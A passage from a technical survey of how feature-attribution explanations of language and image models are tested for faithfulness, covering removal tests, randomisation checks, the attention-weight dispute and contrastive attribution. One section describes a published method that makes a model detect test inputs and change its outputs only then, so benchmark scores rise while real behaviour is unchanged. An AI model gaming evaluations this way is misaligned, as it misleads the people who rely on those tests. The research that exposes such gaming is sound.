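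The extra training also changed the faithfulness scores. These are results for SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, with probabilities multiplied by 100:

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, after extra training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
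| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |

Anchors searches for a few tokens that almost guarantee the prediction. Its sufficiency was better (lower) than LIME's on the ordinary model but worse after the extra training. Many scores got worse after that training, which Hase and colleagues attribute to how easily off-distribution inputs push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. They warn that better explanation scores are not a reason to prefer the ordinary model.

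When a model is trained on incomplete texts with their original labels, the best it can learn is the probability of the label given the tokens that remain. This is equivalent to drawing the missing tokens conditional on the remaining ones and averaging over the draws, the approach Covert and colleagues defend for Shapley values. A model that has learned this probability can often infer what a missing word contributed from the rest of the sentence, so removing a word that mattered in the full text may barely change its prediction.

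The method also requires control over training, which someone auditing a finished model lacks. F-Fidelity, from Zheng and colleagues (2025), fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs before testing. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that this tests a hypothetical model that understands altered inputs, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model in use. Fine-tuning also takes hours for each combination of model and dataset.

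### Removing part of each embedding

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the model alone and make the removal gentler. They zero some of the numbers in every token's embedding, and more of them for tokens with higher scores. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $a_i$ its attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the altered embedding is

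$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(q_i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and each entry of $\mathbf{e}_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. A deletion test sets $q_i = 1 - a_i$ and a retention test sets $q_i = a_i$. For a token with a score of 0.8 and an embedding of 100 numbers, deletion zeroes about 80 of them and retention about 20.

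The two resulting measures are Soft-NC, for soft normalised comprehensiveness, and Soft-NS, for soft normalised sufficiency. Let $D_0$ be the fall in the predicted class's probability when every embedding is zero. The definitions simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\, f(x) - f(x'_{\text{del}})\big)}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\, f(x) - f(x'_{\text{ret}})\big)}{D_0},$$

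where $x'_{\text{del}}$ and $x'_{\text{ret}}$ are the texts altered for deletion and for retention. Higher is better for both, unlike the original sufficiency. No one has to choose how many tokens to remove, and the sizes of the scores count as well as their order.

To compare the soft measures with the usual hard ones, Zhao and Aletras paired each real attribution with random scores for the same text and counted how often a measure preferred the real one. They used five attribution methods and four datasets:

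| Measure | Hard removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (normalised) | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency (normalised) | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft removal did better, but three of the four results are below the 0.5 expected by chance, and the best is barely above it. Ties may explain some of this, since the formulas turn every negative drop into zero and a tie does not count in favor of the real attribution. The measures may also have been right, and many of the attributions no better than random, as ROAR's results suggested for images. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that real attributions are more faithful.

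It also does not show that the altered inputs are closer to the training data. An embedding with most of its numbers set to zero matches no word, the same objection raised against the path of Integrated Gradients. The formulas also have a loophole, because an attribution that gives every token a score of 1 removes everything in the deletion test and keeps everything in the retention test, so it gets a perfect 1 on both. The results therefore depend on how the analyst scales the scores, whereas hard removal deletes the same number of tokens for every method.

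### Filling the gap with something plausible

Another approach replaces the removed features with realistic ones. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fill the gaps in an image with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many steps. The completed image is coherent and should resemble the training data. Zhu and colleagues report that the judgements from their test, FUD, differ significantly from those of earlier tests and are more reliable.

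A realistic filler can put back the feature that the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their faces and an attribution correctly highlights the face. The test removes the face, and the diffusion model uses the remaining body to fill in another one. The probability of "dog" hardly falls, so the correct attribution scores poorly. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blurring in their deletion test for a similar reason. With a realistic filler, the test measures what a region adds beyond what the diffusion model can infer from the rest of the picture, so the result depends on the training of both the diffusion model and the classifier.

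Deleting words from text causes the same problem. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, one of which fills the gaps with words suggested by another language model and averages the classifier's output over them. This method should produce the most natural text, yet the classifier's accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. A likely reason is that the suggested words add new evidence. For example, if a review loses its main adjective, both "wonderful" and "terrible" fit the gap. If so, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how far an input is from the training data.

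### The same explanation under two removal operators

Basu and Chakraborty's framework, ICE, runs the same retention test with two operators, rather than seeking a perfect one, and compares each result with chance. The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. One operator deletes the remaining tokens. The other replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away a label.

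In an example of ICE, a model classifies the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, while an empty text scores 0.50. If the attribution picks "gorgeous" and "seductive" and the test deletes the rest, the score is 0.72, so these two words retain $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50)$, or 79%, of the signal. ICE then repeats the test with 50 random sets of two words. The attribution beats 46 of them, a win rate of 92%. When the test replaces the other words instead of deleting them, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61, and the win rate drops to 68%.

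The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2025, on four classification tasks. These are some of the win rates for attention scores, where 50% is chance:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI (SNLI with added human explanations) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB (long film reviews) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
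| GPT-2, SST-2 (short film reviews) | 60.6% | 52.4% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks very good under deletion but worse than random under replacement. The choice of operator also changes which attribution method scores higher. Gradient scores won 83.7% of comparisons under deletion, slightly less than attention, and 83.4% under replacement, far more than attention. Most cases were less extreme. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and changing the operator moved 5 of the 28 attention results across that threshold.

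Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradient scores. In some film reviews, gradient scores ranked an opening "a" first and ignored the adjectives. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", but that is too strong for the nine between 45% and 50%, which may simply be uninformative. Still, none of the 18 would stand out on a raw sufficiency score, which isn't compared with chance.

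The random sets control for part of the off-distribution problem. They cancel out the damage that deleting 80% of a sentence does whichever words remain, but not the damage that depends on which words remain. Similarly, scattered pixels and rectangles of equal area gave different results in ROAR. In a smaller test with GPT-2 on short film reviews, the same attention attribution beat random sets in 59.8% of comparisons when the other words were deleted, but only 12.9% when they were replaced with a token for unknown words.

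Replacement again raises the question of what the filler adds. Basu and Chakraborty checked 490 filled texts and found label-related words in 3.7% of them. Win rates on those texts differed from win rates on the rest by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. But checking for label-related words can miss other misleading filler on e-SNLI, where an added noun or "not" can change whether one sentence follows from another. The 42.6% may therefore reflect misleading filler as much as bad attribution.

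Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend reporting both results and treating a gap between them as uncertainty. They also call the two results bounds, but the right answer may not lie between them, because both operators could be wrong in the same direction.

### Removals the model was trained to handle

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn the objection into a condition that any test must meet. They call an attribution faithful, for a given model and a given set of changes to the input, if it satisfies two requirements:

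- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each change to within a tolerance $\xi$. If $\Delta$ is the real change in the target score and $\hat{\Delta}$ the change that the attribution scores imply, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$.
- **Validity:** the model's training included inputs changed in this way, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Agreement is similar to infidelity, but it limits each error instead of averaging the squared errors. Validity is a new requirement, and an attribution could fail it even after predicting the effect of every deletion exactly, if the model had never learned to handle texts with missing words.

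By this standard, many of the tests described so far are invalid for the models they were used on. Replacing words with "mask" in a BERT classifier is a borderline case, because BERT's original training included that token but its classification training usually does not. This may be why "mask" did well in the comparison by Hase and colleagues.

Madsen and colleagues meet the condition with Steerling-8B, a language model that is trained to fill in masked tokens and so learns to treat a mask as missing information. Even then, a deletion test is valid only to a degree, because training masks tokens at random. When the attribution is good, the test removes every emotional word from a review and leaves the rest in place, which random masking rarely does.

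The drawback is that masking has to be part of training. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token from complete text, which contains no token that means "nothing here". Madsen and colleagues say that fine-tuning can add this ability later, with weaker guarantees. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison does not isolate the effect of masking on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and Steerling-8B has an extra component that routes its predictions through labelled concepts. For a next-token model already in use, meeting the validity condition requires changing the model, so the test no longer evaluates the one people are using.

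## What a good faithfulness score does and does not show

Deletion and retention tests alter the input, so they always risk measuring how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs. Other checks leave the input unchanged and either alter the model or use one that researchers trained to rely on a feature they chose.

### Scrambling the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an attribution that stays the same when random numbers replace those weights cannot be describing what the network learned. The model-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) checks whether an attribution method meets this minimal requirement. It computes a map for a trained image classifier, randomises the weights of the last layer and computes the map again. It then randomises each earlier layer in turn, recomputing the map each time, until no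 learned weights remain.

Randomizing the classifier's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM a lot. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps however many layers were random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any classifier.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, which scrambling does not affect. Suppose two pixels have values of 5 and 0 and gradients of 2 and 3, so their gradient times input scores are 10 and 0. If scrambling changes the gradients to −1 and 4, the scores become −5 and 0, and a map of absolute values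 still shows the same bright pixel.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. On handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Later work found that the results of these tests depend on the task, so a method can fail them even if its maps depend on the model's weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed on these images because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

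Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections:

- **The test rewards noise.** It gives the best result to the method whose maps before and after scrambling are least alike, and two maps of independent random numbers are about as unlike as maps can be. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.
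- **Scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact.** If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both times.

They also ran an occlusion test that blurred the highest-scored regions first. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP, which had done badly under randomisation, clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This result does not prove that Guided Backprop is faithful, because several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP and blurring has the weaknesses of any removal operator. Their second objection also does not explain why Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when every layer was random. The randomisation test is still useful for raising suspicion about a method, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

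### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had often treated a network's attention weights as an explanation of its output. In the networks discussed here, an LSTM turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. An attention layer then assigns each hidden state a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted average of the hidden states.

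In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two things they would expect if attention weights explained a model's prediction. First, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, but their average rank correlation with gradient scores was only 0.35 to 0.47 on six of seven classification datasets and about 0.1 on the seventh. Second, different weights should lead to a different prediction. In one negative film review, the attention was on "waste", and the network gave "positive" a probability of 0.01. They found weights that focused on "was" instead and left that probability at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

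Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but not the second, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each review, so no trained network had produced the alternative weights. They also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

They proposed four tests of their own:

1. They gave every word equal weight. On two news datasets this barely lowered performance, so those datasets cannot settle whether attention explains anything.
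2. They retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The variation was small for short film reviews but large for some medical records.
3. They trained a whole network to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. It found different weights, but less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had.
4. They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, and measured how well it did the task.

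These are the simpler network's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

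The original weights did better than the alternatives on three of the four datasets, so they are not arbitrary. This shows that they mark words useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. Alternative weights may also be harder to find outside classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the third test failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

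### Models with a planted answer

Neither side knew which words its networks relied on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built image classifiers that relied on features they did know. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the photographs could predict the label. They then altered the images in one class, for instance by adding a watermark. A network that classifies over 95% of new images correctly must be using the watermark, so nearly all of the attribution should fall on the area where watermarks appear. This holds for unmarked images too, because the network can recognise their class by the missing watermark.

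Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 passed 95%. None of the five attribution methods reliably found the right area. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would place 40% there. SHAP was better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones. The methods also tended to be better at detecting that a watermark was present than that it was absent. A method that works by altering the image can easily cover up a watermark but is unlikely to create one.

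For text, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. Its attention gave them 8.6% of the weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label. When the predictive articles were in the second half, the useful and the useless articles each got roughly 12% of the attention weight, averaged over eleven training runs.

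This is strong evidence against reading an LSTM's attention weights as scores for words. The weights are probably unreliable as word scores because each hidden state also contains information about neighbouring words, so weight on "beer" may really be weight on the "the" before it. Consistent with this, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately.

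A method that finds a watermark may still miss a subtler flaw. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a similar model that has to use a known feature, and checking that the chosen method finds that feature, before explaining a real model.

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) avoid the special training. They join sentences from different classes into one text, explain the prediction of one class, and check whether the attribution favours the sentences from that class. Of six methods tested on three tasks, Integrated Gradients was the best overall, considering both faithfulness and the computation required. The assumed right answer is less certain here because it comes from the labels, not the classifier. If a classifier wrongly treats a word in a sports story as evidence for "business", an attribution that reveals the mistake gets a lower score.

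### When methods disagree

People who explain real models have no known correct attribution to check against, so many compare methods instead. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution in their work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

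Krishna and colleagues measured how much six methods disagree. For text, they used an LSTM that sorts news by topic, and compared the 11 words that each method scored highest, about a quarter of a typical text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. That measure is very strict, since the rankings A, B, C, D and B, C, D, A contain the same words but have none in the same place. The share of words that appear in both lists is more informative. For gradients and gradient times input, it was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for two random rankings.

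The choice of features also mattered. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same large patches, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as in the example of the two investments. But users often do not know which of these they want to measure. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting attributions and asked which they would trust, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

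*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between attribution methods part of a model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This spares users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can still share an error.

### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found a way to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency results while leaving the predictions and explanations for complete texts unchanged. They exploited how easy it is to tell a text with missing words from a complete one:

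1. Train a second network, the detector, to recognise whether a text is complete, consists only of the highlighted words, or has had the highlighted words removed. In the last two cases, the detector also infers the class that the model originally predicted.
2. If the text is complete, return the original model's output.
3. If only the highlighted words remain, return a probability of 1 for the predicted class.
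4. If the highlighted words are missing, return a probability of 0 for that class.

Suppose the model gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 when the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With the detector in place, the second probability drops to 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest value possible for this review.

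On the film reviews from the ERASER benchmark, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Explanation | Original model | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words scored higher with the detector than LIME's words did without it. The paper reports identical random-word scores for a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error. But the detector also raised every other comprehensiveness score in both datasets.

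Such a model's scores are technically accurate, because its output does collapse when the highlighted words are missing. But its users only give it complete reviews, and on those it behaves like the original. Nobody would deploy such a model in good faith, but a developer who chooses between models by their comprehensiveness could accidentally favour a milder form of this behaviour. Comparing attribution methods on a single model is safer, provided that nobody has tuned the model for the test.

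EVAL-X is a benchmark designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for instance by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". It tests how well a separate model, trained on texts with random words masked, predicts the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues also achieved the best possible scores on this benchmark, using two simple codes of the general kind it was designed to catch.

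### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some questions cannot be answered reliably from attribution scores, however well a method does on benchmarks. The questions are about how the model behaves near one input. A refused loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the approval score. The theorem has three main conditions:

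- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients qualify.
- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** Whatever behaviour near the input the user is asking about, the class must contain models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
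- **The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.** The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously.

The user sees the attribution and applies some rule to choose between two answers, such as "a higher income helps" and "a higher income hurts". Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of being right when the second answer is true, and specificity its chance when the first is true, each for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

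$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the attribution can do better.

A single feature is enough to show why. Take an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and two models:

$$f_A(t) = t, \qquad f_B(t) = \min(1.5t,\ 2 - t).$$

Both $f_A$ and $f_B$ return 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises $f_A$ to 1.1 and lowers $f_B$ to 0.9. The score depends on the distant baseline, while the question is about behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can depend on just one of them.

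The theorem does not cover every attribution method. The gradients at the input are 1 for $f_A$ and −1 for $f_B$, so they distinguish the two models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. The theorem also does not apply to models known to be linear, whose behaviour most methods recover. The scores can still correctly account for the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which is what completeness guarantees.

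The theorem's implications for words are less clear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a feature that records whether a word is present has only two. Embedding coordinates vary continuously, though users seldom ask what happens if one of them rises slightly.

The theorem is also about the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse average performance for a simple family of one-feature models, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$. Under their conditions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time, which is unreliable but still better than chance.

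Their experiments suggest that the problem is not confined to contrived models. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image test measured the effects of single pixels, which few people would want to know.

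The theorem is narrower than some secondary accounts suggest. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet its two requirements, and it does not address whether methods agree. Yet Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to their description. It proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rank the features differently.

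### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that questions about nearby behaviour are unanswerable. Once the user has defined the question, they recommend running the model on nearby inputs and looking at the outputs. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance $\delta$, one picks $n$ random values in that range and answers "yes" if the output changes for any of them. This never gives a false "yes". If the true effect reaches at least $\varepsilon$, and the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting it is at least

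$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs of the model give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels under a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

A direct query can only test for something the auditor already suspects, such as a watermark. An auditor who doesn't know what to suspect still needs something like attribution to form a hypothesis, which a direct query can then test.

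### Importance and direction inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with direct interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder and are not words. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable concept.

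The study used one-sentence film reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from these internal features, and computed attributions for the probes' outputs. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives the rank correlation between the attributions and these changes. "Importance" compares only their sizes, while "direction" also takes account of their signs:

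| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (identical here) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the correlations above 0.25 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The attributions gave a weak indication of which features mattered but none of the direction of their effects. The linear probe's weights gave some indication of direction but none of which features mattered. For the neural probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more than any of them did with the measured effects, so their agreement was poor evidence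 that they were right about GPT-2.

Part of the failure on direction comes from averaging the scores in the table over many reviews. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean in the reviews being explained and its mean in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same kind of review, so the size and sign of the difference are mostly due to chance. Scores for individual reviews did better on direction, but still correlated only weakly with the measured effects. Among active features in the neural probe, their average correlation was 0.094, against −0.438 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores did better on importance, at 0.371 against 0.077.

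The study's attributions explain the probe, but its interventions change GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. The SHAP scores for the linear probe are exact, so their poor match with GPT-2 cannot come from an error in explaining the probe. The study is therefore better evidence against using a probe's attributions to explain a language model than against SHAP itself.

In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether the attributions identified the internal features that had changed. They scored this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 when they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence. It scored only 0.520 when they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of these cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes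 small changes in many features, each too slight to detect. Zhou and colleagues' watermark networks showed a similar asymmetry, so attribution may be a poor guide when an output depends on something missing from the input.

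## Choosing which output to explain in generated text

The methods and tests so far take the target score for granted, because a classifier returns one label. When a model writes a whole sentence, the analyst has to decide what to explain. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, used a prompt about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida. It ended with "His personal interests include", and they explained the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." Someone who asks why the model wrote this could mean at least five things:

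| Question | Target score |
|---|---|
| Why "golf" at this point? | The logit or log-probability of "golf" |
| Why "golf" rather than "tennis"? | The logit of "golf" minus the logit of "tennis" |
| What shaped the model's expectations at this point? | The change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens |
| Why this exact response? | The log-probability of the whole response |
| Why a response with this meaning? | The similarity between this response and a newly generated one |

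The answers can differ a lot. Miglani and colleagues estimated Shapley values for five features of the prompt, replacing each with an alternative of the same kind, such as another city. The last column below gives the sum of each feature's scores for the three activities. The sum is also a Shapley value, because the log-probability of several words is the sum of their separate log-probabilities.

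| Feature | "golf" | "hiking" | "cooking" | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

The city has the highest score for "golf". Its effects on the three activities nearly cancel out, so an explanation of all three together ranks "lawyer" first and gives the city a score close to zero.

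### One token rather than another

Explaining a single token treats one step of generation as a classification. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that this combines too many decisions in one explanation. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". The prediction reflects grammar, which calls for a verb ending in "-ing", as well as what dogs do and what people want them to stop doing. Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains the verb's form but not why the model chose "barking" over other verbs.

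Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model preferred the target token $y_t$ to a chosen alternative, the foil $y_f$. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the logit of token $y$ and $x_{\neg i}$ is the text with the embedding of token $i$ set to zero, the contrastive version of occlusion is

$$\phi_i = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big].$$

Suppose that zeroing "from" lowers the logits of both "barking" and "crying" by 3, while zeroing "dog" lowers them by 2 and 0.5 respectively. Ordinary occlusion gives "from" a score of 3 and "dog" 2. The contrastive scores are 0 and 1.5, so "dog" ranks first. Gradient methods need only replace the gradient of $q(y_t \mid x)$ with that of $q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)$. In the GPT-2 example, "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking".

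Contrasting two tokens also removes the need to choose between logits and log-probabilities. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a number shared by all tokens, so the difference between two tokens is the same on both scales.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences in which one word determines what is grammatical. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores did, and their advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction. The test assumes that GPT-2 relied on the word a grammarian would choose, so it partly measures plausibility.

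They also ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student saw sentences with two candidates for the next word and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured, with or without an explanation. The sentences were balanced so that GPT-2 was right half the time. There were 4,000 answers in total:

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
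| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Occlusion | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive occlusion | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions did significantly better, but each method gained only about a dozen correct answers out of roughly 800. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful, the students did little better than chance with any method. The contrastive versions had their clearest effect on how useful people found occlusion.

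The method also requires a foil. The foils "crying" and "walking" led to different explanations of the same prediction, and the model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of other candidates. Contrastive attribution works best when the user already has an alternative in mind, such as the right answer to a question the model got wrong.

### The whole next-token distribution

A prompt token can affect the probabilities of other possible next tokens without affecting that of the token the model generated. Suppose three next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and masking a word in the prompt changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the model generated the first token, a score based only on that token's probability is zero for the masked word, even though masking it swaps the other two probabilities.

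Pramanik and colleagues include such effects by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities $p_k$ and the probabilities $p'_k$ after masking,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p'_k},$$

which is 0.42 in this example. The divergence is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word made the chosen token more or less likely. Their method, HETA, adds this divergence to a measure of how sharply the log-probability of the chosen token curves as the word's embedding changes. A high HETA score can therefore mean that a word affected the chosen token, its competitors or both.

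### Scoring a fixed response

To explain a whole response, the most common approach is fixed-response scoring, which means changing the prompt and measuring the probability of the original response without generating a new one. If $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the original response and $x'$ the altered prompt, the target score is

$$F(x') = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}).$$

The model takes the altered prompt followed by the original response as input, and one forward pass gives all the probabilities. The measurement involves no random sampling, so repeating it gives the same number.

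The drawback is that every token is scored as if the model had already written the original tokens before it. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth and the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the year from the context makes the first sentence less probable but may hardly affect the second, because the model can still read "1990" in its own response.

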